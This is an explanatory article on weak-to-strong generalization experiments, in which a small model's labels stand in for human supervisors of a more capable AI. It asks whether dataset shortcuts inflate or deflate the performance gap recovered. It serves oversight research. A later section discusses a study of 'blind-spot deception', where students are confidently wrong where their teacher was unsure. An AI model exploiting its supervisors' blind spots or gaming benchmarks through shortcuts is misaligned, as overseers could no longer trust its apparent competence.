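# Do dataset shortcuts inflate weak-to-strong generalization results?

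## What does a weak-to-strong experiment measure, and what is a dataset shortcut?

When researchers train an AI model on the answers of a less capable one, the trained model often ends up more accurate than the model that supplied the answers. A team at OpenAI named this effect weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023, and researchers have since used the same kind of experiment to compare methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Most of these experiments use public benchmarks, collections of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks contain superficial patterns that give away some of the answers, and a model that picks up such a pattern can score well without learning what the benchmark was meant to test. It is therefore unclear how much of the measured gain comes from better judgement and how much from these patterns.

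### Why a weak model stands in for people

AI companies steer their models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that started this line of work, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human supervisors could not reliably check whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run. Their labels would be incomplete and sometimes wrong, and it is hard to predict what a much more capable model would learn from them.

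Testing this with real people requires a task that has known correct answers and on which the model beats its human supervisors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used one such task, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators got about 60% right, and a well-trained model got 80%. Such tasks are scarce, so most researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the system that outperforms people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still describes the experiment in these terms. This version is cheap and fast because it needs no human participants, and researchers can repeat it with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key.

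The larger model might gain nothing, because its training rewards it for reproducing the smaller model's labels, including the mistakes. But it could still improve on those labels by using what it learned in pretraining on huge amounts of text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also represents whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to draw out an ability the model already has. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the critical question as whether the strong model would follow its supervisor's underlying intent even on problems where the labels are incomplete or flawed.

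### The procedure, step by step

Burns and colleagues turned every language benchmark into yes-or-no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into several question-and-answer pairs, and the model had to judge whether each answer was right. They kept the numbers of right and wrong pairs roughly equal in training and exactly equal in the test set, so that guessing scores 50% on the test.

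1. They split the examples in half, and kept examples that share a question or a passage in the same half.
2. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half, with correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
3. They ran the teacher on the second half and recorded its predictions as probabilities (0.7 for "right", say). These are the weak labels.
4. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and no correct label enters its training.
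5. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task at all.

Finally, they scored the teacher, student and ceiling models on the same test examples, against correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so "GPT-2-level" in their results means a small model from that family, not the original GPT-2.

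The score that summarizes the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, as it was trained to do, gets a PGR of 0.

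PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between teacher and ceiling. With a teacher at 86% and a ceiling at 90%, a student at 88% also has a PGR of 0.5, though it beats the teacher by only two points.

### What the first experiments found

Across 22 language benchmarks, ranging from ethics and commonsense reasoning to sentiment, students almost always beat their teachers. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level teacher, though their detailed results vary. PGR rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students, but the median across benchmarks was only about 25% when the smallest teacher supervised the largest student.

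For that same pairing, a change to the training objective which they call the confidence loss raised the median to nearly 80%. It adds to the usual penalty for departing from the weak labels a second penalty, for departing from the student's own current verdicts rounded to a plain yes or no. A student that is already fairly sure of an answer can therefore keep it when the teacher's label contradicts it. In symbols:

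$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of mismatch between a prediction and a label, $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the weak label, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to "yes" or "no". The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. The rounding threshold adjusts so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which uses the fact that the benchmark is balanced.

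With this method, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5-level accuracy under GPT-2-level supervision. But the loss strengthens whichever answer the student already favors. This helps when the student favors the right answer for the right reason, but the loss doesn't depend on why the student favors it.

EleutherAI replicated the basic effect. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. It scored the models by how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones instead of by plain accuracy. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from the loss at that scale.

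Gains on other kinds of task, such as predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, were smaller from the start. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built tests on chat preferences, mathematics and code, and removed patterns that a model could exploit. Most established methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on these tests, although AI agents that searched for better methods later reached 0.97 on the chat task. Because the models and tasks also differ from those in the earlier experiments, the comparison can't show whether removing the patterns caused the low initial scores.

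### Artifacts, shortcuts and the intended concept

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the standard account of dataset shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They describe a trained model's behavior as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers, and classify rules by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Others succeed on both, including the rule the designers intended and rules that work only because of incidental features of the data.

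In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are in the other two. The network could distinguish them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. All three rules work on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures can't reveal which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

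The *intended concept*, here the shape, is the property the designers want the model to judge. An *artifact*, here the corners, is a pattern in the data that comes from how the dataset was made and has nothing to do with the intended concept. A *shortcut* is a model's decision rule that uses an artifact, so it works on the benchmark but fails where the artifact is absent. A dataset can contain many artifacts that a particular model never uses.

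Most photographs of cows, for example, show them on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues stress that collecting more photographs does not fix this, because most cows in the larger collection are also standing on grass.

Language benchmarks also contain shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, its makers showed premises to paid crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers' writing habits had left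 patterns throughout the dataset. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negating something is the quickest way to write a false sentence, and enough workers did it that words like "nobody" and "never" became strong signs of the contradiction label. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing the phrase "nobody is" in the data it analysed was labelled a contradiction.

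These labels are all correct, and what the hypothesis says about the woman does contradict the premise. Gururangan and colleagues locate the fault in the distribution of the examples, so checking the labels more carefully would not reveal it.

Examples where the shortcut and the intended concept disagree can reveal a model's reliance on the shortcut. For instance, the hypothesis "The shop is not open on Sundays" contains "not" but follows from the premise "The shop is closed on Sundays". The shortcut gives the wrong answer here, so this is a *conflicting* example. An *agreeing* example is one where the shortcut gives the right answer. Benchmarks with strong artifacts contain few conflicting examples, almost by definition. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports the number in a training set from MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text. Of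 the 206,175 examples, 1,521 are entailments whose hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". That is about 0.7%, too few to change average accuracy by much even if a model gets every one wrong.

### Salience

When several rules fit the labels, the usual explanation for why a student learns one of them is *salience*, meaning how readily a feature is available in the model's internal representation. In EleutherAI's Bayesian interpretation, the weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's crude heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the truth, and with limited training that prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

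A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only a model's internal activations, gives a rough measure of salience. Burns and colleagues trained such probes with correct labels on a subset of their language benchmarks. Probe accuracy was 72% on the original strong model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on weak labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. But "correct" here means matching the benchmark's labels, and a probe can use an artifact to match them as easily as a fine-tuned model can.

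A concept can also lack salience for a task, even when it is very easy to detect. In their work on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and nothing connected the word "sun" to that question. Their method, which uses no labels, did no better than chance.

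Salience favours the intended concept only if nothing else in the data is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets often meet this condition but real tasks often will not, which would make results on the test datasets too optimistic.

### What PGR leaves open

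PGR compares three accuracies. It carries no information about which rule produced them.

Suppose the student in the earlier example, which scored 75% between a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 90%, was tested on 1,000 questions, and that a shortcut gives the right answer on 750 of them and the wrong answer on 250. A student that always follows the shortcut gets 750 right. A student that has learned the intended concept imperfectly, and errs on a quarter of the questions whatever their wording, also gets 750 right. Both have a PGR of 0.5. On the 250 questions where the shortcut is wrong, the first student gets none right and the second gets about 188. On new material where the shortcut is unrelated to the correct answer, the first student drops to 50% and the second stays near 75%.

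Only the second student is a success for anyone who hopes to supervise a more capable system this way. The procedure doesn't distinguish the two students, because the teacher's half, the student's half and the test set all come from the same dataset and share its artifacts. The teacher and the ceiling model can also use the shortcut, so it is not obvious in advance whether an artifact raises or lowers PGR.

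Copying the teacher's errors is a separate problem from using a shortcut, though the two are easy to confuse. A student copies errors when it learns to predict what its teacher would answer, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found signs of this. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes later theory, which holds that a student inherits the teacher's errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Copied errors are marked wrong by the answer key, so they pull PGR towards zero. Researchers can look for them in the existing test set by checking how often the student agrees with the teacher when the teacher is wrong. A shortcut gives mostly right answers on the benchmark, so it can be mistaken for a real gain. Exposing it requires examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the test set may contain very few of these.

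If the teacher and the student both call the hypothesis about the closed shop a contradiction, that answer alone doesn't show whether the student copied the teacher's mistake or learned the negation rule from the thousands of other labels that fit it. The teacher probably learned the rule from correct labels in step 2 of the procedure. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) directly studies this overlap between teacher mistakes and shortcuts, using teachers fine-tuned on data in which one group of examples is rare.

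## Can a shortcut raise the measured gain, or lower it?

A shortcut can raise or lower PGR, depending on which of the three models uses it. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of the examples in a benchmark, but on only half of those in a balanced test, which is no better than guessing. The ceiling model has learned most of the intended concept but still relies slightly on the shortcut. It gets 97% of examples right where the shortcut is correct and 77% where the shortcut is wrong, so it scores 95% on the benchmark and 87% on the balanced test. The table shows how PGR changes when the teacher and the student differ in how they use the shortcut. All the numbers are invented.

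| Who follows the shortcut | Test | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student, but not the teacher | Benchmark | 70% | 90% | 95% | 0.80 |
| | Balanced | 70% | 50% | 87% | −1.18 |
| The teacher, and the student much less | Benchmark | 90% | 92% | 95% | 0.40 |
| | Balanced | 50% | 80% | 87% | 0.81 |
| All three models | Benchmark | 90% | 90% | 90% | undefined |
| | Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined |

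### A student that finds a shortcut its teacher missed

In the top two rows, the teacher is 70% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the shortcut, so it scores 70% on both tests. The student learns the shortcut and always follows it. On the benchmark its PGR is (90 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.80, as high as the median that Burns and colleagues reached with the confidence loss. On the balanced test its PGR is (50 − 70) / (87 − 70) = −1.18, because the student has become worse than its teacher at the task the designers cared about.

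The weak labels contain little evidence against a shortcut that the teacher doesn't use. The intended concept matches 70% of the labels, and the shortcut matches 66%. The shortcut matches 70% of the labels on examples where it agrees with the concept, and 30% where the two conflict, because there it matches only the teacher's mistakes. A student that finds the shortcut much easier to learn could settle on it despite the four-point difference.

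### A student that outgrows its teacher's shortcut

In the middle rows, the teacher follows the shortcut and the student partly recovers the intended concept. The student gets 95% of agreeing examples and 65% of conflicting ones right, which works out to 92% on the benchmark and 80% on the balanced test. Its PGR is 0.40 on the benchmark but 0.81 on the balanced test, so the benchmark misses most of a real improvement.

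Both distortions come from the weight that the benchmark gives to agreeing examples:

$$\text{gain} = 0.9 \times (\text{change on agreeing}) + 0.1 \times (\text{change on conflicting})$$

The student that picked up the shortcut improved on its teacher by 30 points on agreeing examples and lost 70 on conflicting ones, for a net gain of 27 − 7 = 20 points. The student that recovered the concept lost 5 points on agreeing examples and gained 65 on conflicting ones, for a net gain of −4.5 + 6.5 = 2 points.

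### No gap left to recover

If all three models follow the shortcut, they all score 90% and PGR is zero divided by zero. In practice their accuracies usually differ slightly, so PGR takes an arbitrary value. With a teacher at 89.8%, a student at 90.1% and a ceiling at 90.3%, PGR is 0.6. If the student scores 89.6% instead, PGR is −0.4. These differences are smaller than the sampling error, which is about one point on a test of 1,000 questions. The same problem occurs without a shortcut when every model has a nearly perfect score.

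Because the teacher trains on the same benchmark, it can pick up any shortcut that a small model can detect. For patterns as simple as the word "never", the teacher will probably rely on the shortcut at least as much as the student does, making PGR too low or meaningless. PGR can be too high only if the student picks up a pattern that the teacher doesn't, or if the weak labels come from another source, such as human annotators.

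The table assumes what each student learns. In a real experiment, a student whose teacher follows a shortcut could keep following it or stop, depending on how readily students reproduce their teachers' mistakes.

### The same number of errors in different places

Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of a teacher's mistakes matters when their number stays the same. They began with a simplified experiment on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They ran each question through a mid-sized language model and recorded the model's internal activations as a list of features. The teachers were linear classifiers that received only the first part of the list, and the students received more of it. A student could reproduce its teacher's answers exactly by ignoring the extra features.

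The students hardly improved on these teachers. They also agreed with the teachers much more often than the teachers were right, a sign that they had learned the teachers' mistakes. The researchers then replaced the weak labels with correct labels, some of which they flipped at random to match the weak labels' error rate. Students trained on these became far more accurate than their labels, because random flips follow no rule that a student could learn.

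A third version added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The students recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

The same team then fine-tuned whole language models on artificial labels. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real teacher's accuracy, but chose the flips in different ways:

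- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the ceiling model was least sure
- on the examples where the ceiling model was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

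Errors on the longest prompts are the closest of these to a dataset shortcut, because one superficial feature determines where the labels are wrong. But they are harder to learn than a shortcut, because the student has to judge the answer and then give the opposite label if the prompt is long, whereas it can imitate a teacher that follows a shortcut without judging the answer.

In the most extreme experiment, the researchers made the weak labels trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that revealed the label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The uncertainty on the 0.046 is about 0.11, so the average gain was indistinguishable from zero, although several tasks still showed a gain.

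The added sentence matches the weak labels perfectly, as a shortcut would if the teacher always followed it. The experiment resembles the middle rows of the table in that respect, and its result is a reason to doubt that a real student would avoid its teacher's shortcut as easily as the invented student does. But the comparison is imperfect, because a sentence stating someone's opinion is much more conspicuous than a statistical pattern in the wording of thousands of examples.

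### How often students agree with their teachers

With labels from real teachers, Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the student and the teacher gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. On yes-or-no questions, agreement above the teacher's accuracy means that the two models are wrong together more often than the student is wrong alone. Under ordinary training, agreement was consistently high, and often well above the teacher's accuracy, on the language benchmarks, chess puzzles and chat preferences.

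The confidence loss reduced students' agreement with their teachers, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, that can happen only if the student corrects more than half of its teacher's mistakes.

Students also learned the teacher's mistakes late. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and about 5 points on chat preferences. This isn't a usable method, since it requires the correct answers, but it gives an idea of how much the copied errors lowered PGR.

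Surprisingly, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate and their training rewarded imitation just as much. The paper suggests that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models when training data is limited.

A simpler reading of the result is also possible: larger students do better on the questions their teachers get wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong teacher is right. One would expect more capable models to do better on these questions whatever labels they learned from.

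### How much of the student's error comes from the teacher?

These graphs became evidence in a debate on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk. The debate began with *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue about AI between a fictional optimist and a fictional pessimist. One comment on it cites the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, a model that learns to predict its raters well will also learn their errors. The optimist in the dialogue points to image classifiers that learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. They performed well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

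A teacher that follows a shortcut violates that condition. It mislabels every conflicting example, so the student gets no correct labels for those examples, even if 90% of the labels overall are correct.

One commenter tried to work out from the agreement graphs how much the copied errors matter. The estimate used rough readings for the language benchmarks:

1. The teacher is right on about 60% of the questions. On these, the student agrees with it about 90% of the time, so the student adds errors of its own on 10% of 60%, or 6% of all questions.
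2. The teacher is wrong on the other 40%. On these, the student agrees with it about 70% of the time, so the two are wrong together on 28% of all questions.
3. The student is therefore wrong on 34% of all questions, and 28 of those 34 points come from learning the teacher's errors.

The commenter concluded that copied errors were already the main thing holding the student back.

The multiplication is correct, but the last step also assumes that every shared mistake was copied, so that the student would have answered all of those questions correctly had it learned from correct labels. Another participant objected that some questions are hard for both models. Two models of similar size make similar mistakes even when neither has learned from the other. Separating copying from shared difficulty requires knowing how the ceiling model does on the same questions, which the agreement graphs don't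 show.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides the missing comparison. The researchers trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues had used. They divided the test questions into four groups by whether the teacher and the ceiling model each got them right. The student accuracies in the next table are the researchers' averages. The other two columns are calculated from three overall figures they report: the teacher answered 79.2% of questions correctly, the ceiling model 86.3%, and at least one of the two 89.2%.

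| Teacher | Ceiling | Share of questions | Student accuracy | Student errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97% | 2.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 72% | 2.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12% | 9.5 |

The student and the teacher were wrong together on about 12.3% of all questions, out of roughly 16% that the student got wrong. By the commenter's method, about three quarters of the student's errors would count as copied. But the ceiling model, which never saw a weak label, also failed on most of those questions. Only 2.8 points are errors that the student shared with its teacher and that the ceiling avoided. (The calculation combines averages, so it is approximate. It gives the student an error rate of 16.1%, and the reported one is 17.5%.)

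This shows that the reasoning can go badly wrong, but the commenter's conclusion may still hold for the experiments it was about. The students in the 2025 study trained with the confidence loss, which reduces copying, and their teachers were 79% accurate. A 60% teacher makes many more mistakes that a student could copy. If the ceiling in the commenter's example scored 90%, it would be wrong on only 10% of all questions, so it would avoid at least 18 of the 28 points of shared mistakes. The student need not have copied all of those, because it can also get a question wrong when the labels were too noisy for it to learn much.

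The last row of the table matters most for shortcuts. If all three models rely on the same shortcut, they all fail on the conflicting examples, and those examples fall into the group that both the teacher and the ceiling get wrong. An analysis of copied errors would count them as shared difficulty. The 2025 study didn't test for shortcuts, so nobody knows how much of the 10.8% comes from a shared shortcut.

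On the questions that make up the 42% in the second row, the student was right and the ceiling was wrong, so the student must have learned something useful from its teacher. The researchers call this complementary knowledge and conclude that the ceiling is not a true upper limit. Some of it could also be a shortcut that the student learned from the teacher and the ceiling didn't use, since a shortcut gives the right answer on most benchmark questions.

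Students reproduced many of their teachers' labels on the examples they had trained on, but followed their teachers less closely on new questions. Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling right, the student was right 56% of the time on training examples, compared with 72% on new questions. Where only the teacher was right, the student was right 59% of the time on training examples, compared with 42% on new questions.

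### Which errors pass to the student

Theoretical work since 2025 offers an explanation for these results. The clearest version is a formula from Li and Cai for a simplified student that inherits only the errors it can represent. Let $e$ be the teacher's error, $e_{\text{in}}$ the part of it that the student can represent, and $e_{\text{out}}$ the rest. Let $A$ be the error that the student would make even with correct labels. Measured as average squared error,

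$$\text{teacher} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

so the student's gain over its teacher is $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - A$. In one of their examples the teachers have an average error of 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in one of them and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest part of the teachers' error falls outside what the student can represent.

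A strong model can easily represent a rule like "negation means contradiction". By this formula, the student would fully inherit the errors a teacher makes by following that rule. But the formula assumes a linear student, and a fine-tuned language model isn't linear. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data.

They also prove that unlabelled data alone cannot show whether a student has improved on its teacher. They construct two situations with identical inputs, teacher predictions and student predictions, but different correct answers. A given teacher's student is worse than that teacher by 1 in the first situation and better by 3 in the second. Without some correct labels, no procedure can reliably do better than a coin toss at telling which situation it is in. A student may disagree with its teacher because it has corrected a mistake or because it has adopted a shortcut, and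 the predictions alone don't show which.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression with many variables. The teacher's error passes in full to the student within the part of the problem that the student learns, while the student suppresses the teacher's noise outside that part. Anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent also limits the student. The student can lose information it could have learned, because it has to fit labels that lack that information.

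Another explanation is that the student averages out its teacher's inconsistencies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gain is more likely when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of the different teachers that training could have produced. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary between training runs, but it wouldn't cancel a shortcut that every teacher learns from the same benchmark.

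The order in which students learn things also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple image classifier that learns from an even simpler one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. This resembles the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in language models.

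All of this suggests that students gain most from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own. Liu and colleagues find the same in their theory of rare groups, where the gain grows as teacher and student become less similar. In experiments, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much the mistakes of the teacher and the untrained student overlapped, beyond what would be expected from their accuracies. The more similar the mistakes on a task, the less the student improved through training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for those weakened the correlation to −0.35. A shortcut that both models already use would make their mistakes more alike, so it could partly explain small gains on some tasks. The correlation can't confirm this, since many other things also make two models'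 mistakes similar.

### Attempts to stop the copying

If copied errors hold students back, removing wrong labels should help. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on math problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Their teacher, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered each question ten times. They kept only the questions it answered consistently enough, and trained the much larger Llama 3 70B on those. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99.

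Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%. That is a real improvement, but the teacher and the ceiling were less than six points apart, so each point of accuracy changed PGR by about 0.18. When the researchers also had the trained student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data, accuracy rose to 81.5% and PGR to 1.2. The student then scored about one point above the ceiling, which is roughly the sampling error on a test of 1,319 questions.

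On MATH, a harder benchmark, stricter filtering removed mostly difficult questions, and beyond a certain point it made the student worse. Filtering also removes only the mistakes on which the teacher's answers vary. A teacher that follows a shortcut gives the same wrong answer every time to an example where the shortcut conflicts with the correct answer, so this filter would keep the mistake.

The confidence loss also helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on labels from the original GPT-2. On SciQ, the confidence loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it lowered PGR from 0.04 to −0.11, which left the student less accurate than its teacher. With a better teacher, the loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 0.18 to 0.33.

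Reducing copying therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement. The loss reinforces the student's own answers, and on BoolQ with the weaker teacher, those answers were apparently wrong too often. The experiment doesn't show why. A shortcut may be the cause, or the labels may have been too poor to get the student started.

### Confident errors that the teacher didn't supply

A student can also make mistakes that it didn't get from its teacher. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the student was confidently wrong about something its teacher was unsure of. They used two datasets of paired chatbot replies in which people had chosen the reply they preferred. For each pair, they scored from 0 to 1 how strongly a model favored the preferred reply. They counted an error as a blind-spot error if the student scored below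 0.25 and the teacher between 0.25 and 0.75.

The researchers trained teachers and students in four ways on each of two datasets, which gave eight settings. Blind-spot errors made up less than 8% of the student's errors in most settings, but 46% in the one that used reinforcement learning for both models on PKU-SafeRLHF.

They then asked what distinguished the settings with many such errors. The best predictor was the variance of the student's scores (how widely they spread), with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation with covariance, a measure of how much the student's and teacher's scores moved together, was 0.60 and not statistically significant. Without the most extreme setting, the correlation with variance was still 0.89.

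Part of that correlation follows from the definition of a confident error, because a student can only be confidently wrong if some of its scores are far from 0.5. In the settings with the lowest variance, the standard deviation was about 0.12, so a score below 0.25 would have been about two standard deviations from 0.5. Such a student makes very few confident errors because it is rarely confident. Eight settings are also very few for a correlation, and Osooli and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

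Variance alone didn't explain the share of blind-spot errors, however. On HH-RLHF, the other dataset, the researchers compared two students trained through reinforcement learning. The student with the lower variance had more than twice the share of blind-spot errors, 16% against 7%. Its teacher had learned by imitating preferred replies, while the other student's teacher had learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the teacher's training affects where the teacher is unsure, and so where the student gets little guidance from it.

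Osooli and colleagues call these errors "blind-spot deception", but they measured only confidence and accuracy, which don't show an intention to deceive. A student that had learned a shortcut its teacher hadn't, as in the top rows of the first table, could produce the same kind of error, because it would be confident on conflicting examples where the teacher was not. The researchers didn't check whether the replies behind these errors shared a superficial feature, such as their length or a stock phrase, as one would expect if a shortcut had caused them.

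## How can shortcuts in a dataset be found?

Researchers have several ways to search a dataset for patterns that give away its labels, most of them developed on natural language inference. Some methods require a guess about where the pattern is, while others need only a model and the data, but people then have to work out what the model found.

### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each example. If the task really requires all of it, such a model should do no better than guessing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the procedure:

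1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis without the premise.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighboring words in a text. Without the premises, it classified 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

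*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a small neural network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six of them, it beat always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and MultiNLI. Crowd workers had been asked to write the hypotheses for both. The problem also appeared in SPR, which researchers had generated automatically from older annotations. The network scored 86.6% there, while the best published model, which saw both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

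The baseline can also split a test set in two. Gururangan and colleagues called an example "easy" if fastText classified it correctly without the premise and "hard" otherwise. The best of three models that did see the premise scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that, but some of the examples fastText got wrong are probably difficult for other reasons too.

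The idea also works when the input isn't a pair of sentences. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for locating the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong, using baselines that use only each step's position. On one of these benchmarks, τ-bench, replaying the run verified a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. When few failures have such a step, the labelled step is almost always where the agent gave up, so a baseline that picks the last step every time is almost always right. On the verified failures alone, position was almost no help in finding the decisive step.

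### Counting words

A partial-input baseline can show that a pattern exists without showing what it is. To identify the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

Besides negations, the top words for contradiction included "sleeping", since a sleeping person isn't doing what the premise describes, and "cat", probably because so many premises are about dogs. None of the top five words appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so fastText's accuracy must come from many small patterns. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

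PMI handles rare words badly. A word that occurs only once has a perfect association with whatever label it happened to get, so researchers have to smooth the counts or set an arbitrary cutoff. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a significance test instead. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences has a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

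where $p_0$ is the share one would expect if the word carried no information. This is 1/3 for SNLI, and would be 1/2 for the balanced yes-or-no questions in weak-to-strong experiments. Here are three invented words in a dataset with three equally common labels:

| Occurrences | With the label | Share | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 72 | 48 | 67% | 6.0 |
| 20,000 | 7,200 | 36% | 8.0 |

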